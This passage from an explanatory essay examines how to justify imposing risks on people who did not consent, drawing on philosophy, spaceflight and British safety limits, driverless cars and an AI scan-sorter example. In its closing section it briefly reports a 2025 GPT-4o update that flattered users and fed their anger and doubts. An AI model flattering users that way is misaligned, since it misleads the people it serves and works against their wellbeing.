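- **Losses even out.** Someone who loses from one decision will gain from others, so a government that always chooses the greatest total will leave nearly everyone better off in the long run.
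- **Winners can pay losers.** Analysts can find the option with the largest total benefit and leave taxes and payments to share it out.
- **Fairness can hurt everyone.** Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) that a government that values fairness for its own sake will sometimes choose policies that make every single person worse off.

The claim that losses even out is plausible when different people lose each time. It fails for a family that lives beside the factory, the motorway and the incinerator, or for patients whose scans every AI system misreads. The reply about payments is incomplete, because the usual test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, and they often don't. Kaplow and Shavell have a good argument against a rule that harms everyone, but it does not apply to the factory's neighbours, who are worse off so that others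 can be better off.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions and asks what could override it. He reaches his answer by revising a series of rules that fail.

Hansson lets people trade the same risk with one another, because requiring each risk to bring a greater benefit to the person who bears it would stop nearly all traffic. A pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey, but she may gain from a system in which everyone, including her, may drive. Hansson also lets people trade different risks. For example, a woman might live near a factory whose products she never buys, and buy the products of another factory that pollutes someone else's street. Both she and the person living on that street can benefit overall.

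Mutual advantage is still not enough to justify a risk. A society could make everyone better off while its upper class lives in safety and its workers do very dangerous jobs for only a marginal gain over living outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore requires a risk to belong to "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. The operator must justify exposing this particular person, not just show that the risk is worthwhile overall. Hansson also holds that such a system overrides, but does not cancel, her right not to be put at risk, so there may still be a duty to her if the harm occurs.

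This rule is more attractive than either a universal veto or a simple total, but it depends heavily on what counts as the system. A hospital could defend almost any tool by pointing out that its patients benefit from modern medicine as a whole. If only the queue counts as the system, the same tool may not satisfy the rule. Hansson described the rule as preliminary and in need of more detail. An operator who uses the rule should have to say in advance which benefits it is counting.

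### Consent that nobody gave

Governments and companies sometimes claim a kind of consent without asking anyone. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) considered consent the most promising justification for centralised decisions about risk, and doubted that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency could do much to justify them. Because nobody can obtain actual consent from large numbers of people, he described three other models of consent. Models that could justify more were also more controversial.

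Tacit consent is consent that people show by their conduct. John Locke thought that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied that this is like saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A patient who arrives for a scan is in a similar position if she has never heard of the sorter or if the next hospital is 80 miles away. If she had learned about it from a clear sign and another hospital across the road had no sorter, her decision to stay would be stronger evidence of consent.

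Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if someone asked them under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, and they usually have good reason to think she would want to live. Extending it to a whole population is harder. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If it would have been sensible for someone to agree to an arrangement, that is a reason to think the arrangement is fair, but it does not mean she has given anything up.

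Theorists also disagree about what people would accept. The economist John Harsanyi thought that someone who didn't know her place in society would choose the arrangement with the best average result. John Rawls thought that people choosing society's basic institutions in that position would make the worst place as good as possible. For a hospital queue, Harsanyi's rule favours whichever order causes less harm overall. A patient who looked only at the worst outcome would have no reason to prefer either order, because someone might die waiting under both. Hansson points out that if everyone did use the same rule, the rule itself would provide the justification, and the imagined agreement would add nothing.

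### Judging a risk before or after the harm

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is based on what people could reasonably reject instead of what they would accept. An act is wrong if it is forbidden by every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each objection must come from a single person's standpoint, so a million small complaints do not add up to a large one. Nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. A principle that allowed killing one man to spare ten million others slight discomfort therefore fails, because his complaint is far stronger than any of theirs.

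This method is clear when everyone knows what will happen, but the consequences of most actions are uncertain. Suppose a city of a million people allows driverless delivery vans. Each resident saves an hour a week, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by a van. If we judge the vans beforehand, or *ex ante*, they are permissible because nobody has much of a complaint. People run larger risks to save an hour, and losing the vans would be a greater burden than bearing the risk. If we judge them afterwards, or *ex post*, they are forbidden because somebody has probably died, and her complaint outweighs any number of saved hours.

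The vans will kill one person a year on average, but if the risks are independent, the chance that they will kill anyone in a given year is only about 63%. Endörfer, who defends judging afterwards, counts a harm as foreseeable if each of n people has roughly a 1/n chance of suffering it, and equates this with near-certainty that someone will. These tests differ, since it would take about three million residents, or three years, to raise the chance of a death to 95%. So if we judge afterwards, the vans might be permissible for one year but not for ten, or in a town but not in a large city, although each resident's yearly risk is the same.

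James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, recommends that contractualists judge risky public policies before their outcomes are known. If they judged afterwards, they could justify almost none of these policies, since most eventually kill someone. He acknowledges that judging beforehand makes it unclear how contractualism differs from cost–benefit analysis. Most people accept that ambulances may break traffic rules, for example, even though this puts everyone in slightly more danger, because anyone may need one someday. He also notes that a driver may ignore the tiny chance of killing someone on a trip to the shops, but an authority that sets rules for thousands of such trips should not. A hospital that sorts 200,000 scans a year is more like the authority than the driver.

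Someone might object that judging risks beforehand would also permit a lottery that forced a few people into deadly medical experiments, provided the discoveries lengthened everyone's expected life. James replies that people have an interest in controlling their own bodies, which may outweigh the lives saved whatever anyone's chance of being picked. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, tries to distinguish such experiments from acceptable risks by whether someone inflicts a harm directly or only creates a risk of it, but finds it hard to say what "directly" means. If it means "intentionally", contractualists have to explain why intentions should matter so much. For example, a hospital may know that some patients will die in its queue, though it doesn't intend any of those deaths.

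Endörfer's main objection to judging beforehand is that it can deny victims the compensation they are owed. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents and give the injured nothing more. Either scheme should cost about $5 million and has an expected value of 50 cents to each resident beforehand. If the flat payment rose to a dollar, someone indifferent to risk would prefer it, so judging beforehand would let the airlines give Jeb a dollar and nothing more for his arm. Endörfer calls this callous. He accepts that cautious people would rather be compensated if they are injured, but thinks a somewhat larger flat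 payment would change their minds.

This is a serious objection to settling everything with one early calculation, but someone can judge the flights beforehand without treating Jeb this way. James holds that a later decision about compensation should depend on what people know at the time. By then everyone knows that Jeb has lost an arm, so his complaint is no longer about a one-in-a-million risk.

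Endörfer also thinks that judging afterwards is less restrictive than its critics suppose. If the airlines pay Jeb enough to make up for his injury, the strongest remaining complaint belongs to people who would have to stop flying, so the flights may continue. Where the harm is death, the number of deaths can decide between equally strong complaints. Ambulances may speed, for example, if speeding kills one person but driving slowly would lead to two deaths. He admits that his view would still forbid the flights if the debris killed people and nobody would die from a lack of air travel. He suggests that perhaps aircraft should not fly over people's homes in that case.

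Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. It takes account of both Jeb's arm and everyone else's convenience, but whoever applies it has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Victims who could be identified

Scanlon himself later moved towards judging beforehand, and credited Johann Frick, whose *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) is the fullest defence of that view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's central example. A virus will kill a million children unless officials choose one of three vaccines:

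- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but fails for 1,000 others, whom officials can already name because a genetic test identified them.

Rüger scores full health at 10, death at 0 and life with a paralysed leg at 8. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to each child, and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99, so every parent who cared only about her own child would choose Vaccine 2. Frick concludes that officials could justify that choice to each child, but could not justify Vaccine 3 to the 1,000 children they knew it would fail. If officials instead judged each vaccine by its results afterwards, they would have to treat Vaccines 2 and 3 alike, and leave a million children with a paralysed leg rather than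 use either.

Rüger then changes the case so that officials have tested the children and know that Vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but have lost the records that show which ones. As far as anyone can tell, each child has a 99.9% chance of full health, so Frick's reasoning permits the vaccine. The same children will die for the same reason, and the only difference is that the records are missing.

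In another of Rüger's examples, a villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the occupants. Rüger scores being disfigured at 9.5, on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for being unharmed. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that he should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected score of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. A bystander who judges by these prospects beforehand should therefore let whoever is in the ordinary box die.

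The answer also depends on how many hostages there are. With 19 heavy boxes instead of 25, the calculation would favour sparing the person in the ordinary box. Contractualism was supposed to rule out adding up slight injuries to decide whether someone dies.

A defender could accept this result, since the hostages themselves, not knowing which box they were in, would want the bystander to choose that way. That answer is reasonable when nobody can find out more, but much weaker when the people in charge could look inside the boxes. According to Rüger, Frick permits a vaccine when officials could identify the people it would harm only with a very expensive test, because there are justifiable limits on what officials must spend to find out. By the same reasoning, officials who could identify those people cheaply don't have that excuse. A hospital with thousands of archived scans from post-surgical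 patients can't defend the sorter by saying that, as far as it knows, everyone faces the same risk.

Judging beforehand can also protect an identified person too strongly. Suppose a mining company can spend its money either on rescuing Jones, who will otherwise die, or on reducing the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since his complaint is much stronger than that of anyone facing an extra 2% risk. But if there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save about 20 lives, and Frick concedes that contractualism alone would then protect Jones too strongly. He would also count the total loss of life. Rüger considers this ad hoc, because contractualism explains little if we add another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer.

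### Applying the theories to the hospital's queue

In the worst case that the sorter's test allows, 200 patients a year are wrongly downgraded. Suppose that two of them die, and that the old first-come order led to ten deaths a year among the same 200,000 patients. (Both death counts are invented.) If the sorter's mistakes are spread evenly across patients, each patient's risk of dying from a delay drops from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000.

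Now suppose that all the mistakes fall on the 10,000 patients who have had lung surgery. The total is still two deaths a year, but these patients' risk rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, and everyone else's drops to zero.

| Position | Mistakes fall evenly | Mistakes fall on post-surgical patients |
|---|---|---|
| A veto for everyone | Forbids the sorter, and the old order too | Forbids the sorter, and the old order too |
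| Nozick | Permits the sorter, unless the hospital promised a place in the queue | Same |
| Cost–benefit | Favours the sorter | Favours the sorter |
| Hansson | Permits the sorter | Forbids it, unless benefits outside the queue count |
| Contractualism, judged beforehand | Permits the sorter | Forbids it |
| Contractualism, judged afterwards | Permits the sorter | Permits it |

Nozick's theory hardly applies to a queue of scans waiting to be read. It protects people's bodies and property, and a hospital that reads a patient's scan late has arguably failed to help her without interfering with either. The theory applies more naturally to a self-driving truck that hits a family's car.

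If the mistakes fall evenly, every theory except the universal veto permits the sorter. Most patients' scans are routine and will wait longer, but a patient usually doesn't know before her scan whether it is urgent. Even a patient who is sure that hers is routine can object only to a longer wait, while someone else might die under the old order. Theories that judge the outcome afterwards also permit the sorter, because people die either way and fewer die with it. The theories agree only if the sorter does save lives.

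The theories give different answers when the mistakes fall on one group. Judged beforehand, each post-surgical patient can complain of an extra risk of 3 in 20,000. If the hospital keeps the old order, every other patient can complain of an extra risk of 1 in 20,000. The post-surgical patients' complaint is three times as strong, so by this standard the hospital should keep the old order, even though eight more patients would die each year. The case has the same structure as Jones and the miners, and Frick would presumably let the number of deaths override the result.

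The hospital can avoid this choice by leaving post-surgical scans out of the sorter and having radiologists read them as quickly as before. Those patients' risk then stays at 1 in 20,000, or about one death every two years, and everyone else still benefits. This leads to fewer total deaths than sorting every scan, and it leaves nobody at greater risk than before. To give post-surgical patients a fair share of the improvement, as Hansson's rule requires, the hospital could read their scans on the day they arrive, since there are only about 27 a day. According to Endörfer, the philosopher Yunmeng Cai holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a safer arrangement would bring a similar benefit. The other theories, except Nozick's, also favor the exemption for their own reasons.

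There may be no such option when a system offers convenience instead of saving lives. Suppose the old order had killed nobody, and the hospital bought the sorter to give patients their results a day earlier, knowing that two patients a year would die as a result. Many patients might reasonably accept a 1 in 100,000 risk beforehand, and a cost–benefit analyst would permit the sorter if 200,000 patients valued the extra day highly enough. Judged afterwards, however, two deaths outweigh any number of earlier results. Van de Poel (2025) observes that decisions about risk can involve uncertainty about moral principles as well as facts, including whether to seek the greatest good or to protect individual rights. With more testing, the hospital could better estimate the number of deaths, but it would still have to decide whether earlier results could justify any.

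## Numerical limits, representatives and consultation in place of individual consent

Regulators have to decide how much risk is too much before philosophers agree on how to justify that decision. When they cannot ask everyone a technology might hurt, they usually set a fixed limit on the risk, let a committee decide for the people exposed, or consult their community.

### Rocket passengers and the people below

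American rules for commercial spaceflight rely on consent for the people aboard a rocket and on numerical limits for everyone below it. Under eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006), a company must tell each passenger in writing about every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure her, that unknown hazards also exist, and that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. It must also tell her how many people have flown in space, how many died or were seriously injured, and the vehicle's own record. She can ask questions in person before she signs a dated consent that names the vehicle.

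Few people who accept an AI system get as much information as a spaceflight passenger. Because the company must state both flights and accidents, she can work out how little a short record proves. Ten flights without an accident are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). She can also decline to fly. Congress has largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) until 2028 from setting safety standards for people aboard, so the consent form is a large part of her protection.

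People on the ground sign nothing. Instead, eCFR's *Safety criteria* limits the casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, that a company may expect from each launch:

| Who is at risk | Expected casualties in the whole group, per launch | Chance of becoming a casualty for any one person, per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public, except people in aircraft | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| People working at neighbouring launch operations | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

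The company must also mark out hazard areas for aircraft, so that the chance of dangerous debris hitting a plane stays below one in a million. The FAA sets these limits, and the company calculates whether its flight meets them. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* quotes the FAA's original reasoning that launches should not expose the public to more than "normal background risk". The FAA defined this as the risks people voluntarily accept in daily life. That is an odd standard for launches, because people on the ground have not accepted the risk.

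The limits apply to each launch separately, so the yearly risk grows with the number of launches. Elon Musk has spoken of as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. If each launch carried the maximum risk allowed, they would cause one casualty a year on average, and someone living under every flight path could face a yearly risk of about 1 in 100.

A yearly cap would prevent this. The FAA raised the idea of an annual risk "budget" for the whole industry with SpARC, a rulemaking committee that includes launch companies, but the members could not agree on it. They did ask the FAA to consider raising the existing limits, which they said were more than 15 years old and now had to cover risks to ships as well. They also argued that strict limits on flying over land push launches over the same stretches of ocean. This is a fair point, because a limit that protects one group can move the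 risk to another. But the companies making the argument would benefit from a higher limit, and it is not clear that the people below would.

Regulators can also remove limits with little notice. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that until June 2026, the FAA let no more than 6,412 aircraft a year cross the outer parts of the hazard areas. The cap gave 95% confidence that falling debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years, which implies a risk of about 1 in 10 million per crossing. An FAA safety council removed the cap in a memo on 8 June, although aircraft still may not enter the most dangerous zones. At the same risk per crossing, ten times as many flights would lower that confidence to about 60%.

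The FAA has been more open about some smaller changes. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), anyone may comment until 9 December on proposals that include a simpler test for vehicles that fall out of orbit uncontrolled. Companies could show that such a vehicle would break into pieces too small to be likely to hurt several people at once, rather than calculate expected casualties. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* that a wider overhaul of the licensing rules should follow in 2027.

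### Why the British public gets a limit ten times lower

Britain's HSE sets limits per year instead of per event. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) ordinarily limits workers' risk of death to 1 in 1,000 per year. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the limit and that level, a company must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

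The workers' limit came from accident records. HSE's report on nuclear power stations found that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced higher risks. The report set a lower limit for the public because workers know the risks and have some choice about them, whereas the public cannot choose and includes people especially susceptible to harm.

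These are good reasons for a gap, but they don't explain why it should be tenfold, and ten is probably just a convenient round number. HSE wrote only that the public's limit "could not be less than ten times lower", and noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying on the roads. The inspector who led a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 for industrial plants in general. The FAA's limits for individuals have the same tenfold gap between neighbouring launch workers and everyone else.

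HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and because public concern usually forces action first. In its best example, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year in the late 1990s, well below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE still took action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at much greater risk. The national average hid the risk to those tenants, just as the scan sorter's overall error rate could hide a higher error rate among patients who have had lung surgery.

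### How much more risk people accept when they choose it

The American engineer Chauncey Starr thought the gap between chosen and unchosen risks was far larger than a factor of ten. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that accident records show which risks a society has decided to accept. He compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

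The data were much too thin for that conclusion. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, pointed out that Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned natural hazards no benefit, so their place on the graph was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another equally reasonable method gave at most $100. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to his original data, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so the ratio between them was not constant.

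*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff and colleagues, 1978) tested Starr's basic assumption by asking people what they thought of various risks. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought current risks were too high. If their views were typical, accident records are poor evidence of which risks people accept, because people put up with risks they consider too high.

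Participants allowed more risk for more beneficial activities, and more for voluntary activities than for equally beneficial involuntary ones. But they made similar allowances for familiar or controllable risks, so some of their apparent dislike of unchosen risks may be a dislike of new or uncontrollable ones. The sample was small and unusually civic-minded, but the study supports a stricter limit for people who had no choice, though not any particular ratio.

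### Emergency research on patients who cannot answer

Researchers sometimes need to test treatments on people who are unconscious and may die within the hour. Since 1996, a US Food and Drug Administration rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has let them do so without consent under strict conditions. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental treatment must offer her a prospect of direct benefit. The rule also requires that the treatment has to start before researchers could obtain consent from someone entitled to give it for her.

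An ethics committee decides whether the trial meets these conditions. Researchers must first consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and tell the public about the trial's plans and risks. They must inform the patient or her family as soon as they can, and she may then leave the trial. An independent committee monitors the data, and the researchers publish the results.

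The rule did not prevent a serious dispute over PolyHeme, a blood substitute that its maker, Northfield Laboratories, tested on badly injured Americans from 2003 to 2006. People could refuse in advance by wearing a bracelet, but only if they had heard of the trial. Ambulances carried no blood, so there was a strong case for trying PolyHeme on the way to hospital. But the trial also kept patients on it for up to 12 hours after they arrived, when real blood was available. Three bioethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, objected that the hospital stage did not meet the conditions for waiving consent. Of the patients assigned to PolyHeme, 13.4% died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance.

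The participating hospitals' ethics committees had approved the whole plan. American committees need at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution, so insiders can easily outnumber members who might think like a patient. Some committees are businesses that researchers pay for reviews. In 2009 GAO investigators made up a surgical gel and a company to sell it, and submitted a plan to test it on people. One commercial committee approved the plan unanimously, while two others rejected it as unsafe.

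The hospital could not use the emergency rule's reasoning to avoid telling most patients about its sorter, because most people who come for a scan can talk. It could still adopt the rule's duty to inform people afterwards, by telling a patient if the evening check or a later audit finds that the sorter wrongly downgraded their scan.

### Communities that can refuse

Consent-based siting lets a community refuse a hazardous facility. In Sweden, the nuclear industry's waste company looked for towns willing to consider a permanent store for spent fuel. Storuman voted no in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and the company left both. Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station, agreed in 2020.

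A community that consents by vote still includes people who voted no, and someone has to decide which community gets the vote. In January 2013 Copeland Borough Council, in north-west England, voted to stay in the search for a British nuclear waste site. Cumbria County Council, which covered a larger area, voted to withdraw on the same day, and the search there ended. Each council could claim to represent the people affected, but neither could speak for those who would live above the waste in a thousand years.

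Offering money can make people less willing to agree. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey of residents of central Switzerland about a proposed nuclear waste store. About 51% said they would accept it, but only 25% did when the question included generous compensation. The offer of payment apparently weakened many residents' sense that hosting the store was a civic duty.

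Consultation without a veto is much more common. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* tells decision makers to find out what worries people and why, as well as doing the technical analysis. This can improve a decision, but officials still make it. In August 2023 San Francisco objected to an expansion of driverless taxis, partly because the cars had got in the way of firefighters. California's Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, heard the city's objections and approved the expansion by three votes to one.

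### Driverless cars and other road users

The passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen to ride in it, but a cyclist in the next lane has not chosen to share the road with it. Pedestrians can avoid the cars only by staying indoors. Some pedestrians have died in crashes involving partly automated cars, including a young woman whose death in Florida led to a large jury verdict against Tesla in 2025.

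Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects other road users with a safety standard stated in words rather than numbers. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. They must consult organisations that represent road users, among others, but they make the final decision. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

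This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. But there are no statistics for careful and competent drivers as a group, so compliance is hard to test.

Surveys suggest that many people want more than either standard. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) attribute such demands partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she is twice as safe as other drivers will see little benefit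 in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled different release dates for self-driving cars. They found that allowing the cars when they were only 10% safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over time than waiting until they were nearly perfect. This result depends on the cars becoming common and continuing to improve. It also does not settle whether the people killed by the early cars would have a legitimate complaint.

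The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driving up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, and the comparison depends on how they adjusted for minor crashes that human drivers never report. That adjustment matters less for serious crashes, and the differences are large. By RAND's calculation, the mileage was still far too low to compare deaths alone.

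By these figures, Waymo's cars would comfortably meet the tolerable level in Liu's survey for serious crashes, yet the disputes have continued. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December to update their software. None of these incidents injured a child, so they barely affected the injury statistics, but they exposed children who ride school buses to a particular fault. Parents in Austin could reasonably object to that even if the cars made the city safer on average.

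A crash in January 2026 showed how hard it is to apply the standard of a careful driver. A Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver, according to its model, would have hit the child at about 14. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Waymo was comparing reactions after the child appeared, while the regulator was asking how the car should have been driving before then. A very careful driver might not have braked as fast as the car, but might already have been driving at 10 miles an hour.

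Outsiders cannot start such an argument without the facts of a crash. In the reports it filed in 2025 about its taxi service in Austin, Tesla withheld the descriptions of what had happened from the public, including local cyclists and pedestrians, as confidential business information, though the regulator could read them.

### A limit for the scan sorter

The hospital can use HSE's limit for the public, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, as a first draft of its own. If, as before, one in a hundred wrong downgrades is fatal, a patient who has one scan a year reaches that limit when one scan in 100 is wrongly downgraded. The sorter's overall upper limit of 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of that rate. But its upper limit for post-surgical patients was 2%, which gives a 1 in 5,000 risk of death, twice HSE's limit. The hospital therefore could not use the sorter on them yet.

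A fairly small amount of extra testing might fix this. By the rule of three, 300 clean scans from post-surgical patients would show that the group's risk is within HSE's limit. For patients who have four scans a year, the rate would have to be four times lower, which would take 1,200 clean scans to show. To show that the risk from a yearly scan was below 1 in a million, the hospital would need 30,000 clean scans, which is three years' worth of post-surgical scans.

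HSE's figure is too high to be the only limit, though. If all 200,000 patients faced a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 20 would die each year, twice as many as under the old first-come queue. A better rule is that no group of patients may face a greater risk than it did under that queue. In the invented example that risk was 1 in 20,000, so each group would need 600 clean scans. If every group meets this limit, total deaths can't rise either.

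Someone has to decide which groups the rule covers. Post-surgical patients, children, people with rare lung diseases and people scanned on the oldest machine are all obvious choices. The hospital may never collect 600 scans from some of these groups, in which case its radiologists should keep reading those scans in the old way. The hospital also has to measure how long each group waited under the old order, preferably before it switches on the sorter and loses the baseline.

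The hospital should set the limit, with its patient representative's agreement, before seeing the test results, because afterwards it could pick one that the sorter happens to meet. It should also publish any later change with its reasons. Without these safeguards, the hospital could relax the limit during a busy winter, as the FAA relaxed its cap on aircraft when the launch schedule grew.

### Discrimination and wrongly refused benefits

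HSE set numerical limits only for risks of death. Even among deaths, it found no agreed way to weigh a child's against an elderly person's, or a death from cancer, which people particularly dread, against other deaths. Many harms from AI are even harder to compare on a single scale.

Discrimination is difficult to measure because several reasonable measures of it can conflict. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to flag fraudulent claims. In one district, 200 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and in another, 50 are. In both districts, the system finds 80% of the fraud, and 80% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. By these two measures it treats the districts alike, but it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 honest claimants in the first district (5%) and only 10 of the 950 in the second (about 1%).

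An honest claimant in the first district is therefore about five times as likely to face a false accusation. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable except in special cases, such as when the groups have equal rates or the predictions are perfect. A regulator could limit any one of these measures, but it would first have to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

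The harm from wrongly refusing a benefit also varies widely. One family may wait a month for money it can manage without, while another may lose its home, so a regulator would learn little from an average. Unlike a death, a refusal can often be reversed, so the number of people harmed depends heavily on how quickly the office corrects its mistakes.

An automated system can harm people while working as designed. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme estimated what welfare recipients had earned in each payment period by averaging their yearly income. It used these estimates to demand repayments from more than 400,000 people, many of whom had earned unevenly and owed nothing. The law did not allow the government to calculate debts that way, but a limit on how often the software departed from its instructions would have detected almost nothing wrong. The people who received the demands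 needed to see how the government had calculated their debts, and they needed access to someone with the power to cancel them.

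## How long an acceptance lasts: updates, monitoring and withdrawal

A limit on errors protects people only while the system meets it. Suppose the hospital's chief executive accepts version 4.2 of the scan sorter in April, based on the March test. By summer, patients may face a risk she never considered, although her signed acceptance is still on file.

### Why an acceptance goes stale

The supplier may change the software. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. The company's tests before release had looked good, but it began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

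The conditions in which software is used can also change while the software stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the software was raising false alarms.

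Staff change their habits too. A radiologist who finds nothing wrong for three months may start to rush the evening check, letting more wrong downgrades through even though the sorter is as accurate as before.

Sometimes only the hospital's knowledge has changed. The chief executive accepted a limit of 200 wrong downgrades a year, or about 17 a month. If radiologists find 30 in the first month, the true rate is almost certainly above that limit, and probably was already above it when she signed.

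### Expiry dates, triggers and a way to stop

An expiry date deals with slow changes that no single event reveals. The chief executive might accept the sorter for twelve months, after which the hospital must stop using it unless she signs again. This reverses the Air Force's temporary procedure, under which silence counted as acceptance. But if the sorter saves lives, patients could die because she was away when the acceptance expired. The hospital should therefore start its review two months before the expiry date.

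The acceptance should also list the conditions it covers, such as the software version, the scanners used in the test, adult patients only, and enough time for the evening check. If the hospital later buys a new scanner, someone has to make a fresh decision about scans from that machine.

A trigger set only at the accepted limit would react too late. If the sorter normally makes two wrong downgrades a month, eight in one month would happen by chance only about once in a thousand months. Something has probably gone wrong, even though eight is less than half the limit. The hospital needs one trigger for exceeding the limit and another for a sudden change from the usual number.

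Both triggers depend on a reliable count. A radiologist who finds a clot in a late scan might not report it if that would embarrass the colleague who did the evening check. The hospital could avoid this by having its records system list every urgent finding in a scan that the sorter had ranked as routine. If a medical device may have caused a death, American hospitals must also report it to the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days. This allows the supplier to warn other hospitals.

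Someone on duty must be able to stop the system and know how to do it. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, staff had received 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which increased the losses.

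The hospital's duty radiologist should be able to switch back to the old queue without asking permission, but only the chief executive should be able to restart the sorter. An unnecessary stop would delay some urgent scans, but it would usually last only until morning.

### An update six weeks after sign-off

Suppose version 4.3 arrives six weeks after the chief executive signs for 4.2. The sorter has ranked about 23,000 scans in that time. Radiologists have read them all and found no wrong downgrades, which lowers the 95% upper limit on the rate of wrong downgrades for version 4.2 from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,700. These results are not evidence about 4.3, because the supplier may have fixed one fault and introduced another.

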